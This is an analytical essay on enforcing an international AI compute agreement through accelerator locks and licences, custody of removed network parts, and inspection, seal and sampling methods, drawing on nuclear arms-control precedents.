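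A permissive action link (PAL) prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States developed PALs because it worried about its weapons on allied soil. Around 1960, American inspectors in Germany and Turkey found local pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with working nuclear bombs. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry told the inspectors he would shoot the pilot if a plane suddenly took off, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

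President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending nuclear weapons to European allies until there were plans to install locks, according to the National Security Archive. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. The military resisted, but came to see that locks would let it spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. In 1974, the defence secretary learned that many short-range weapons still had no locks.

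The operator enters the code from outside the weapon, and a decoder deep inside blocks the arming circuits until it receives the right one. Later models also disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tampers with the lock, and the weapon then has to go back to the factory.

The limit on tries matters as much as the length of the code. If a lock with a six-digit code allows ten tries, a thief who guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. Without the limit, a thief who entered a new code every ten seconds would open it within four months.

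None of this hinders the owner, who can send the code along with the order to fire. PALs restrain host countries such as Belgium, but not the United States. That is partly why it could offer the technology to other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union in 1971, without gaining any control over their weapons. A lock can help enforce an AI agreement only if someone other than the accelerators' owner holds at least one of the keys.

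### The dispute over the Minuteman code

A code also gives no protection if the people it should stop know it. Bruce Blair, a de-alerting advocate and former Minuteman launch officer, said that until 1977 crews unlocked Minuteman missiles with a code of eight zeros, because the Air Force worried more about delays to a launch than about an unauthorised one. This lock was part of the launch system, not a PAL, which is inside the weapon.

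The military told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual states that the code switches are normally set to 00000000, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. In 1977 the Air Force installed new panels that needed a code from the launch order. According to its official history for that year, the Air Force wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep. To do so, it had to end the control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the code from the centre.

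These documents strongly support Blair's main point that crews already had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. The denial could still be literally true if the Air Force did not count a default setting as a code. Either way, an inspector who saw the panel in 1973 would have found a working lock but learned little about whether it restrained anyone.

### Locks for accelerators

O'Gara and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which an accelerator works only if it has a valid licence. The licence could be a short message stating which accelerator it covers, what that accelerator may do and when the licence expires. Each approving party would add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The owner would load the licence, and the accelerator would check the signatures and compare the expiry date with its own protected clock. If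 either check failed, the accelerator would not run.

The most developed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each accelerator in an enclosure with a second, secure processor. All data going in or out passes through this processor, which can block or encrypt it. If sensors detect tampering, the system erases its secrets and permanently disables the accelerator.

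The secure processor can also keep a running total of computation. Each result an accelerator passes on carries a record of how much computing went into it. The next secure processor adds up these records and can block the results from being combined if the total exceeds the limit. This works even over a slow link, so a flexHEG could stop low-communication training, which removing the switches does not do.

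The rules are part of the secure processor's firmware, its built-in software. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the firmware could require an update every three months, for example, and block the accelerator if none arrives. A government that installed an update the day before leaving an agreement could then run its accelerators for another three months, long enough to finish many training runs. Expiry gives little protection if the ordinary rules permit large clusters. It would be safer if the ordinary rules allowed only small clusters and a large cluster needed a separate, short-term licence.

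### How many parties should approve

An update would take effect only if enough parties signed it. If a change needs k signatures out of n, any k parties can approve it and any n − k + 1 can block it. Suppose two rivals each hold b keys, and neither should be able to approve or block a change alone. The number of signatures must then satisfy

b < k ≤ n − b

If the United States and China hold the only two keys, one each, no number of required signatures works. Requiring one signature lets each country release its own accelerators, while requiring two lets each shut down the other's by refusing to sign. Giving a third key to a neutral party and requiring two of the three signatures solves this.

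However, the neutral party could then help one country start a large training run over the other's objection. The parties could avoid this by requiring two signatures for routine updates and all three for a licence to run a large cluster. One party's refusal would then prevent a large training run but would not interrupt inference.

### Prototypes and legislation

No one has shown publicly that such a lock can withstand an attack by a government. In 2024, a project alongside Petrie and colleagues' report was building a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000. The unit was not meant to meet all the security requirements, and Petrie and colleagues expected development to take several years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that many of the technologies for checking AI agreements had yet to be built or stress-tested.

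For more than 20 years, companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for the small processors that protect encryption keys, and designers can build on these. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they get so hot. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt accelerator shedding its heat through 2 centimetres of copper would run about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. They think better cooling can solve this, but they are less sure whether a state could defeat even the best enclosures.

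American legislation is about tracking accelerators, and the Chip Security Act is meant to stop them from being smuggled to China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has not yet passed.

A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March that would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of checking that exported chips have not gone to forbidden destinations (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Periodic audits would be enough, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years, if at all. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the bill's supporters, points out that the text rules out any requirement for a "kill switch", which Nvidia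 also opposes. A lock that enforced an AI treaty would be a kill switch in this sense, so it would need a different law.

Tracking is closer to widespread use. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's account that Nvidia representatives told him they could implement the bill's measures. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company gave no start date, and cites an estimate that such methods can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That accuracy may be enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not that somebody has reconnected it to a cluster.

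### How locks and removal compare

The ratings in this table are inferences from the designs and from the earlier estimates for removed parts.

| | Licences and locks | Removed parts |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reverse by agreement | Minutes to days | Weeks to months |
| Resistance to a state that owns the accelerators | Unproven | Lasts until the state recovers or replaces the parts |
| Fit with existing accelerators | Poor without retrofits | Good, if the parts come out undamaged |
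| What inspectors can see | Very little without testing the lock | Empty slots and sealed crates |
| Effect on inference | None, if the rules allow it | Slows large models on some hardware |
| Possible abuse | Key holders could stop or restrict every accelerator | The custodian could refuse to return the parts |

A code lock can be reversed quickly, which is convenient when the parties agree to end a halt, but it adds no delay once a violator has the keys. A violator who gets hold of removed parts still has to transport them and put them back in the racks. Designers could add a delay to the lock by making accelerators wait 60 days before accepting a licence for a large cluster, much as a time lock on a bank safe keeps even the manager out overnight. That delay would depend on the accelerator's clock, which is in the owner's building.

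Physical possession of the accelerators is a more serious problem. A state could spend years looking for a way around the lock, using a few accelerators in a secret laboratory. Once it found one, it could unlock all its accelerators of the same model. If each took an hour, 500 technicians working eight-hour days would need about 33 days to unlock 131,072 of them. If the method needed only software, they might finish in a day or two. A state can rehearse reassembly too, but it still has to obtain thousands of parts and move them into the data centre, where inspectors might notice.

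A lock that destroys the accelerator when someone tampers with it only partly solves the problem. If tampering ruined nine out of ten accelerators, the owner of this cluster would still have about 13,000 working ones, more than six times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

An unlocked accelerator also looks like a locked one, so inspectors would have to test it, for example by trying a forbidden operation on it, and trust the test. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the main problems with features built into the chip. China would be wary of a lock in an American accelerator, since the designer could have left a way to shut the accelerator down. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and keeping the secure processor on a separate chip, where rivals could examine it more easily.

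Code locks carry a greater risk of abuse than physical removal, because one decision can affect millions of accelerators. A group of key holders, or thieves who stole enough keys, could use compulsory updates to impose rules that the owners never accepted. Petrie and colleagues propose that owners always be able to return to a permanently approved set of rules that limits only the size of clusters. This would suit separation well, because owners could keep running inference even if the key holders could no longer agree.

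Critics also warn that compulsory chip features can create new weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a backdoor for the US government. A researcher found a serious flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is imperfect, since Clipper gave access to private conversations and a cluster-size limit need not reveal any data. But a flaw in a lock would be just as hard to fix once companies had installed the hardware.

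### Combining removal now with licences later

Removal and locks have different weaknesses, so an agreement could use both. Custodians would immediately take parts out of existing clusters, while factories switched to making accelerators with multi-party licences. Scher and colleagues plan a similar sequence for monitoring. Inspectors would first have continuous physical access to chips, and tamper-resistant mechanisms would later allow more uses with fewer inspections.

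A violator would use whichever cluster it could restore first, and if a cluster has both protections, the slower job again sets the delay:

time until hardware is ready = shortest, over all clusters, of max(time to restore parts, time to defeat lock)

The table uses illustrative times. It assumes that a violator can buy or seize replacement parts and install them in three weeks.

| Cluster | Parts restored | Lock defeated | Ready to train |
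|---|---|---|---|
| Old accelerators, parts removed | 3 weeks | No lock | 3 weeks |
| New accelerators, lock only, bypass prepared in secret | Nothing removed | 1 week | 1 week |
| New accelerators, both, bypass prepared in secret | 3 weeks | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| New accelerators, both, lock holds for six months | 3 weeks | 6 months | 6 months |

The parties should therefore remove parts from new clusters too, at least until they have good reason to trust the lock. If the lock holds, it prevents a violator from getting around the removal by buying substitute switches or training over slow links.

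However, the new locks would not lengthen the overall delay while a country still had enough old accelerators for a forbidden run, because it could restore those in three weeks and leave the new ones locked. Waiting for the old hardware to wear out would take too long. If a country had a million old accelerators and retired a fifth of those left each year, it would still have more than 100,000 after ten years.

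The parties could speed this up by exchanging old accelerators for new ones with the same total computing power. If a new accelerator did the work of five old ones, 200,000 would replace a million. Inspectors would have fewer to check, but they would have to watch the old ones being destroyed. Alternatively, Petrie and colleagues suggest that technicians could retrofit existing accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, with tamper-evident protection and new firmware. But tamper evidence only helps if inspectors have access to the accelerators, and it does not stop the owner from using them in the meantime.

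Licences could also make a staged release of parts safer. When the first tenth of the switches came back, the key holders could license only a tenth of the accelerators to work together, for two weeks at a time. After a false alarm, they could let the licence lapse while crews packed the switches up again.

At some point the parties would have to decide whether to trust the lock alone and stop storing parts from new clusters. Baker and colleagues recommend running trial programmes and having experts try to break the proposed devices. Failed attacks by outside experts would be encouraging, but a government that found a way in would have a strong reason to keep it secret. The parties could first test the lock at a few sites and return those sites' switches, as long as the sites together had too few accelerators for a forbidden training run.

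## Choosing who holds the stored parts

If an agreement relies on removing parts, somebody has to keep them and decide when they go back. The owner's government could store them in its own depot under foreign seals, or an international body could run a depot on the owner's soil. A third country could hold them, or each side could hold the other's. The table compares what would happen in each case if a government decided to break the agreement. The entries are inferences, and the times cover only getting the parts out of the depot.

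| Arrangement | Who can open the door | What happens on withdrawal | Time added | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's depot, foreign seals | The owner, by breaking the seals | The owner takes the parts | Hours | Secret removal if the cameras fail |
| International depot on the owner's soil | The body's staff, or the owner's troops | The body returns the parts, or the owner seizes them | Hours to days | Seizure by the owner |
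| Third country | The host and the custodian | The host returns or confiscates them, depending on the terms | Days if the host gives in, otherwise until the owner finds replacements | Pressure on the host, tampering, blocked transit |
| Rival's depot | The rival | The rival probably keeps them | Until the owner finds replacements | Espionage, tampering, use as a hostage |

No custody arrangement can add more delay than the time needed to replace the parts. Storing transceivers abroad would therefore delay one large cluster by a few weeks at most, however reliable the host is. Storing large transformers abroad could add a much longer delay because their manufacturers are booked for years, though transformers are awkward to ship.

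### Foreign seals in North Korea

North Korea is a well-documented case of foreign seals on a government's own premises. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, it froze its small reactor at Nyongbyon and the plants that made the reactor's fuel and extracted plutonium from the used fuel. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze. In October 2002, the US government reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The following month, according to the Congressional Research Service, the consortium that supplied fuel oil under the deal stopped shipments at American urging.

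The collapse took less than three weeks. The dates below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), except the date of the fuel movement, which comes from PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002).

| December 2002 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | North Korea announces the end of the freeze and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras |
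| 14 | It rejects talks with the IAEA and says it will take the necessary steps itself |
| 21 | Inspectors report that it has cut most of the seals at the reactor and disabled surveillance equipment |
| 22 | It cuts the seals on a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contain plutonium |
| 23–24 | It breaks the seals at the fuel plant and the plutonium plant |
| By 26 | It has moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor |
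| 27 | It tells the IAEA that the inspectors must leave |
| 31 | The last two inspectors are due to leave |

The IAEA told its governing board it could no longer verify whether North Korea had diverted nuclear material. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions, but Scher and colleagues note that these did not stop the programme.

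The seals gave other governments a clear warning but caused almost no delay. An IAEA official later recalled that the North Koreans covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while inspectors watched. Nine days passed between North Korea's first letter and the first reported cuts, and only because it chose to write before cutting. It expected to need another one to two months of engineering work to restart the reactor.

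A sealed depot for AI parts would work in much the same way. If each pallet holds 20 switches and each lorry carries 26 pallets, ten lorries could take away all 5,120 switches of the idealised 65,536-accelerator cluster, so the delay would have to come from reassembly. In the earlier example with quarterly inspections, a violator could gain up to three months before anyone noticed. A working alarm on the depot would still remove that head start, as long as the violator used the stored parts and not new ones.

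North Korea also argued that the freeze was part of its deal with Washington, so the IAEA had no say in ending it. The IAEA replied that a separate safeguards agreement still required many of the seals. An AI agreement should avoid this dispute by stating that the seals stay on even if a related bargain, for instance on chip exports, collapses. This clause would make a breach easier to recognise, though it wouldn't physically prevent one.

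### Weapons containers in Nepal

After a ten-year war, Nepal's government and its Maoist rebels agreed on 8 December 2006 that the rebels would keep the keys to their own stored weapons. The *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (PA-X, 2006) required the Maoists to store their weapons in containers at seven main camps. The United Nations supplied one lock for each container, and the Maoist camp commander held the key.

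The UN relied on detecting unauthorised openings. A camera monitored the containers day and night, and a device on each door recorded when it opened. Opening a door without first switching off the alarm set off sirens in both the UN's office and the commander's. The Maoists could also keep a total of 525 registered weapons for their guards across the main and smaller camps.

Inter Press Service reported that the government and the UN wanted to separate the Maoist rebels from their weapons, while the rebels insisted on similar conditions for the state's army. Under the agreement, the Nepal Army stored as many weapons as the Maoists and kept its own key. According to RAOnline, UN teams fixed a barcode to each army weapon before it went into one of 14 containers.

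Each side probably found the arrangement easier to accept because it held the key and could have rearmed within minutes if the other attacked. This suits parties who mainly fear a surprise, and it would suit an AI agreement if reassembly took long enough for other governments to respond to the siren.

The rule of equal numbers would not transfer so well to AI hardware. Under Plan A's figures, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity before the deal and China has 8 per cent. If each stored the parts for 8 per cent of world capacity, China would have no connected clusters left and the United States would still have nine-tenths of its capacity connected. The parties would have to agree on how much each may keep connected, which is harder to negotiate than storing equal amounts.

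### An international depot on the owner's soil

An international body could hold the keys instead of the owner. Foreign custodians can work in another country for decades, as American squadrons do at NATO bases in Europe, but they stay with the host's consent. A few dozen unarmed staff could not stop the host's army from taking the parts back.

International staff at the depot would matter more against a company or a rogue agency. Neither could open the depot without the government's help, and the government would have to send police or soldiers past the staff. That would make the breach public, give officials a chance to refuse, and probably delay the breach by hours or days.

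The body could add more delay by disabling the parts if somebody breaks in. If staff crushed the connectors on a few thousand switches, the raiders would have to find replacements. However, frightened staff might destroy a network worth hundreds of millions of dollars over a misunderstanding, and the parts would no longer be available if the agreement ended peacefully. The rule would need to require approval from at least two people, and probably from someone outside the country.

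### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in a third country, Kazakhstan, since 2019. The reserve is for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. The IAEA owns and controls this fuel bank, which can hold up to 90 tonnes, and Kazakhstan operates it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant.

Kazakhstan's host agreement with the IAEA, in *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), covers many of the issues a depot for AI parts would raise. Nobody may search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate the IAEA's property. Outsiders need the consent of the agency's Director General to enter, except for safety and security inspectors, the plant's operators and emergency crews. Kazakhstan must ensure that the operator records and reports such visits. The IAEA's staff may enter at any time, though Kazakhstan can escort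 them. The agency may also add its own locks and seals.

Under the agreement, the IAEA pays one euro a year for storage, and Kazakhstan pays for electricity, heating and its own staff. If Kazakhstan breaks the agreement and the uranium has to be moved, it also pays for the move. NS Energy reports that donors, including the United States, the European Union and the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, contributed $150 million to set up the bank and run it for ten years.

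The IAEA must send Kazakhstan a list at least 90 days before importing or exporting anything. An AI agreement could slow lawful returns with a similar rule, under which the host would publish each request and hold the crates for 90 days. The rule would be less effective against a violator, who could buy new transceivers during the wait.

A landlocked host also depends on its neighbours for overland transit. According to The Times of Central Asia, the project needed transit agreements with both Russia and China. If Kazakhstan stored American switches that had to travel overland, either neighbour could delay their return. Choosing a host with a seaport would reduce this risk, as would storing transceivers, which are light enough to fly out.

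The IAEA fuel bank took almost nine years from board approval to the first delivery. Switches need no radiation safety rules, so a warehouse for them should open much sooner. A larger difference is that the agency owns the fuel and keeps it for countries in need, so no government gave up part of its own capacity by sending it there. The bank is good evidence that a host country can give a custodian legal control over a building, but it gives little evidence about whether the United States or China would ship its best switches abroad.

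### Confiscation on withdrawal

In the notes to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of moving "key AI infrastructure" to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. They leave this out of the treaty text, which they say is limited to minimal deterrence. Their definition of AI hardware covers networking, power and cooling equipment, so the idea could extend to stored parts.

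Kazakhstan promised never to confiscate the material it stores. An AI host agreement would need an exception to such a promise, allowing confiscation after a specific finding, and somebody would have to make that finding. Under the draft, the Executive Council can order a country to give up AI hardware, but the United States and China could each veto the order.

Confiscating the parts discourages governments from leaving, but it also gives a government that might leave a reason to hide duplicates beforehand. If the host returned the parts after a notice period, governments would have less reason to hoard and would find it easier to join. They would also know that everyone could restart. In a scheme meant to gain time, confiscation is a better response to deliberate cheating than to lawful withdrawal.

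### Mutually assured compute destruction

Mutually assured compute destruction, the enforcement method in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, applies a similar threat to whole data centres. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it would cover data centres built after the deal. A rival could cut off the codes that keep the chips running. It could also send troops to seize the buildings, in which case the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. He would rather see such a seizure in Mongolia or Canada than missile strikes on data centres in Northern Virginia, which could start a world war.

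Forethought doubts that the attack would come in time. A cheating country might secretly disable the shutdown codes and fly in troops to defend its data centres. The arrangement also gets harder with a third power. If Europe put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would depend on China to destroy those within Chinese reach, and China and Europe could collude. China would also fall further behind the United States by carrying out its threat. In Plan A, it has more than half as much computing capacity as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much once both sides have to rely on their reserves.

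Storage abroad spares other governments from having to attack anything, but it only delays a violator, whereas destruction would cripple it.

Kokotajlo wants the destruction of computing capacity to be so expensive that nobody threatens it over a tariff. Seizing a warehouse of switches would cost the world economy far less, which makes the threat more believable but also more tempting in an unrelated dispute. The agreement would therefore need strict rules on who may order a seizure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, criticizes the plan for describing how governments would see and destroy each other's computing capacity but including almost nothing on how they would make decisions.

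### Each side holding the other's parts

A rival is the custodian least likely to return the parts to an owner that breaks the agreement, but it is also the one the owner would least trust with unsupervised access. Over several months, the rival's engineers could study the switches, copy their software or add a hidden way to shut them down.

The owner would have to check every returned switch for tampering. At an hour each, 40 technicians working eight-hour days would need 16 days to check 5,120 switches, and they might still miss some tampering. An owner that expected tampering might prefer to buy new switches. The rival's threat to keep the old ones would then have little force, because the owner would not want them back.

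The owner could reduce this risk by sealing its crates and posting its own inspectors at the rival's depot. But it could still lose the parts in a war or trade dispute, even if neither side breached the AI agreement. The country with more clusters would also have more at stake, because it would hand over more hardware.

### Ownership and compensation

Most of these parts belong to companies. Scher and colleagues would leave large data centres privately owned but monitored. They suggest the US government could gather chips under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which lets it take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

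A government could buy the stored parts or compensate their owner while they are in storage. The network for 65,536 accelerators costs about $491 million by the earlier estimate. If it loses its value evenly over four years, compensation for the parts alone would be about $123 million a year. The owner may lose much more because its accelerators can no longer train large models, depending on how much inference it can sell instead.

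Letting the company keep ownership is cheaper, but the company could then sue to recover its parts, or its creditors could claim them if it went bankrupt. The Kazakh agreement appears to protect property that the IAEA manages as well as property it owns, so a similar agreement could give a custodian legal immunity for equipment that still belonged to the company. The storage agreement should also specify who pays if the depot burns down.

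Fair compensation would help the agreement last. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. Companies losing money on idle hardware would have a similar reason to press for its early return.

### Why a government might accept foreign custody

Governments would dislike giving a host power over their industry. Kokotajlo acknowledges that putting data centres in Mongolia or Canada would be a large concession, because the host could destroy them too. He also says he has heard that the United States would never agree to build its data centres in Mongolia.

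Governments should find it easier to give up crates of switches than parts of a nuclear arsenal. The data centre and its jobs stay at home, inference can continue, and losing the crates would not leave a country undefended. The main attraction is that the rival's switches would be out of its reach too. A government that would refuse to store its switches abroad for nothing in return might agree if its rival were delayed by the same amount.

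Finding a host may take bargaining. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* observes that some countries are trying to attract AI data centres while American communities increasingly resist them. A depot uses little power or water, so it should meet less resistance, but it brings a host few jobs and no computing capacity. Hosts would probably want money or a say in the agreement. Kokotajlo imagines offering Mongolia a view into the data centres and perhaps a share in them.

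### Matching custody to trust

If two governments trust each other's intentions but worry about individual companies, storing the parts in the owner's depot is enough. Cameras, door recorders and sirens like those used in Nepal would quickly show that parts had been removed, and the arrangement is cheap and easy to end.

An international depot on the owner's soil suits governments that expect each other to comply for now but worry about a change of leadership. A new government would have to openly override the custodian to take the parts back. However, this works only if reassembly is slow, because the depot itself adds little delay.

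Governments that expect each other to cheat whenever it benefits them need a third country to store the parts that take longest to replace. They should also keep inspecting the accelerators for substitute parts. Holding each other's parts requires rivals to trust each other with the hardware, so it is probably best as a small pledge on top of another arrangement.

Using two hosts would make an early release less likely. Suppose one stores the switches and the other the transceivers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to pressure from the owner. If the chances are independent, there is only a 1 per cent chance that both give in. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a lawful return, the owner has a 19 per cent chance of not getting back all the parts it needs.

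For the United States and China today, storing some parts at home and the rest abroad seems the most workable arrangement. If a tenth of the parts is too few for a forbidden run, each country could keep that share at home under seal for the first stage of a staged release, and send the rest to third countries. The shipments should leave as soon as the agreement takes effect, because a government that has begun to suspect its rival will not send its parts abroad. After several years of clean inspections, the two countries could bring some of the parts home.

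## Sealing, counting and watching the stored parts

No matter who holds the parts, inspectors have to check that the parts are still in the depot, that the racks they came from are still empty, and that the owner has no undeclared parts. The ratings in the table are inferences from nuclear inspections and from how clusters work.

| Claim | Main evidence | How strongly inspectors can verify it |
|---|---|---|
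| These parts are still here | Counts, functional tests, seals and cameras | Strongly, if inspectors tested the parts before sealing them |
| These racks are still empty | Surprise visits, cameras and measurements of the remaining links | Fairly strongly at declared sites |
| No undeclared parts exist | Sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers | Weakly, because a failed search proves little |

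No published procedure appears to cover stored network parts, so the steps below adapt nuclear practice and proposals for tracking accelerators.

### Declaring the clusters and their parts

The owner first declares every cluster. The declaration should give the location, the number and type of accelerators, the wiring plan, and the serial number of every part that will go into storage, as well as any spares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar registry for AI chips, in which countries report where their chips are and inspectors check that a random sample of them is there.

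Inspectors can find some errors in a declaration before they visit. The idealised cluster of 65,536 accelerators needs 5,120 switches. If its owner declares only 4,600, either the network was slower than usual or 520 switches are missing from the declaration, and the wiring plan should show which. The parties could let owners correct their declarations without penalty for the first few months, because large companies make honest mistakes and a government that has hidden some parts may decide to declare them.

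### Inspecting the emptied racks

Once crews have removed the parts, inspectors compare the racks with the wiring plan. They photograph the empty slots, seal the panels that cover them, and plug and seal the unused ports on the network cards. They also have to trace the remaining cables and measure their bandwidth. By the earlier estimate, a single 1-gigabit link to each rack would leave the owner almost a quarter of its training capacity.

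Later visits could follow the rules of New START, which allowed each side up to ten inspections a year at missile, submarine and bomber bases. Podvig and colleagues explain that inspectors named a base at short notice, and the host then had an hour to stop moving anything large enough to be or contain a missile. The inspectors chose one launcher and counted its warheads. Nearly the same procedure could confirm that missiles carry no warheads, and with some changes it could confirm that a storeroom is empty.

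An hour before an inspection would give a data centre's owner too much time to hide cables. In that time, 100 technicians each unplugging one cable a minute could remove 6,000, about as many as it takes to rejoin six groups of 1,024 accelerators. Cameras would therefore have to watch the racks between visits. The owner would still have to hide the cables before every inspection, and if outsiders had a 20 per cent chance of noticing each time, they would have an 89 per cent chance of noticing at least once in ten attempts.

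### Identifying and testing each part

A serial number on a label is weak evidence that the hardware is genuine. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, which alleges that they filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to pass an audit by the manufacturer after the real servers had gone to China. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, they allegedly put new labels and serial-number stickers on some of the same replicas.

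One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that another defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges.

Inspectors therefore need to see the parts work. They could connect a switch to their own test equipment, send data through every port at full speed, and read the identity stored in the electronics as well as the one on the label. The speed test matters because a cheater could build a convincing switch around a slower chip. If a switch holds a secret key, inspectors could also have it sign a random number they choose, to prove that it is not a copy.

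Liquid-cooled switches are easiest to test before crews drain and remove them. Inspectors could run test data through the whole network while it is still in place. They would then have to keep each part in sight from the rack to the crate, because a swap on the way would make the test worthless.

Each stored item also needs a tag. *New Approaches to Tamper and Intrusion Detection for Safeguards and Transport Security*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory presentation, defines a tag as a device or built-in feature that uniquely identifies an object. Some tags consist of reflective particles scattered through clear plastic in a pattern that is extremely hard to copy. Inspectors could put one on every switch. Transceivers are far more numerous, so inspectors could tag the crates and rely on the serial number in each transceiver's memory.

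### How many parts to check

Testing every part would take too long. At ten minutes each, one inspector would need about 107 eight-hour days for 5,120 switches. A random sample is enough to reveal a large loss. If a share f of the parts is missing or fake, and inspectors check n of them, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share missing or fake | Sample for a 95 per cent chance | Sample for a 99 per cent chance |
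|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 44 |
| 5 per cent | 59 | 90 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of parts inspectors need to sample depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. Suppose a country stores 6 million transceivers, six for each of a million accelerators. To reconnect 65,536 accelerators, it would have to remove 6.6 per cent of the transceivers, and inspectors who sampled 45 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. To reconnect only 6,144 accelerators, it would have to remove 0.6 per cent, and inspectors would need to sample 487 for the same chance. Scanning that many at ten seconds each would take less than an hour and a half.

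The same formula works for racks. In a cluster of 1,820 racks with 72 accelerators each, 6,144 accelerators fill 86 racks. If the owner had reconnected those 86, inspectors who opened about 60 racks at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

Inspectors have to choose the items themselves, at random and on the day of the inspection. An owner who knew which crates they would open could put all the good parts in those. Inspectors also need a larger sample when the test is weak. If it recognises only half the fakes, they have to check 119 items instead of 59 to find a 5 per cent loss.

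### Packing and sealing

Seals save inspectors from repeating the full count. At 20 switches to a pallet and 1,000 transceivers to a crate, the parts of the idealised cluster fill 256 pallets and 394 crates. Twenty inspectors could scan all the transceivers in about seven working days while crews packed them, then close the pallets and crates with 650 seals.

According to LANL, a seal only leaves evidence of entry, while a lock delays or discourages it. Most seals reveal a break only when someone inspects them. The table describes the main types used at nuclear sites, according to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* and *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology*.

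| Seal | What it records | How inspectors check it | When they learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap on a wire loop, in use since the 1960s | Damage to the wire or cap, with unique markings inside the cap | They cut the wire and take the seal to Vienna to compare the markings | After the next visit and the check in Vienna |
| Newer aluminium and plastic seal | Damage to unique patterns etched into its surfaces | A handheld reader, on the spot | At the next visit |
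| COBRA fibre-optic seal | Changes to a light pattern, which closing the seal creates by cutting some of the fibres at random | They shine a light through it and compare a photograph with the original | At the next visit |
| Electronic fibre-optic seal | The time, date and length of every opening | They read its encrypted memory on site or remotely | At the next reading, which can be remote |

An electronic seal also records when it is opened, so the owner's staff can open a crate for an agreed reason, such as maintenance, and inspectors can compare the recorded times with the declared work. Crews could weld shut the steel containers holding parts that nobody expects to need for years. The IAEA has a laser scanner that maps a weld in fine detail, so inspectors can rescan the weld later to check for changes.

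Checking seals takes a lot of work. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. If inspectors checked all 650 seals on one cluster's parts every month, three or four clusters would require about as many checks as the agency made worldwide that year. Remote reading would greatly reduce travel, but inspectors would still have to visit to make sure each seal was on the right crate.

### How easily people can defeat seals

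Defeating a seal means opening it, then closing or replacing it, without the inspector noticing. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) summarises tests of 244 types of seal by a team at Los Alamos. One well-practised person with simple tools could defeat half of them in 43 seconds or less, and the average was 1.4 minutes. The tools and supplies typically cost $5. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. The team had not found a seal that needed a high-tech attack, even among those for nuclear use.

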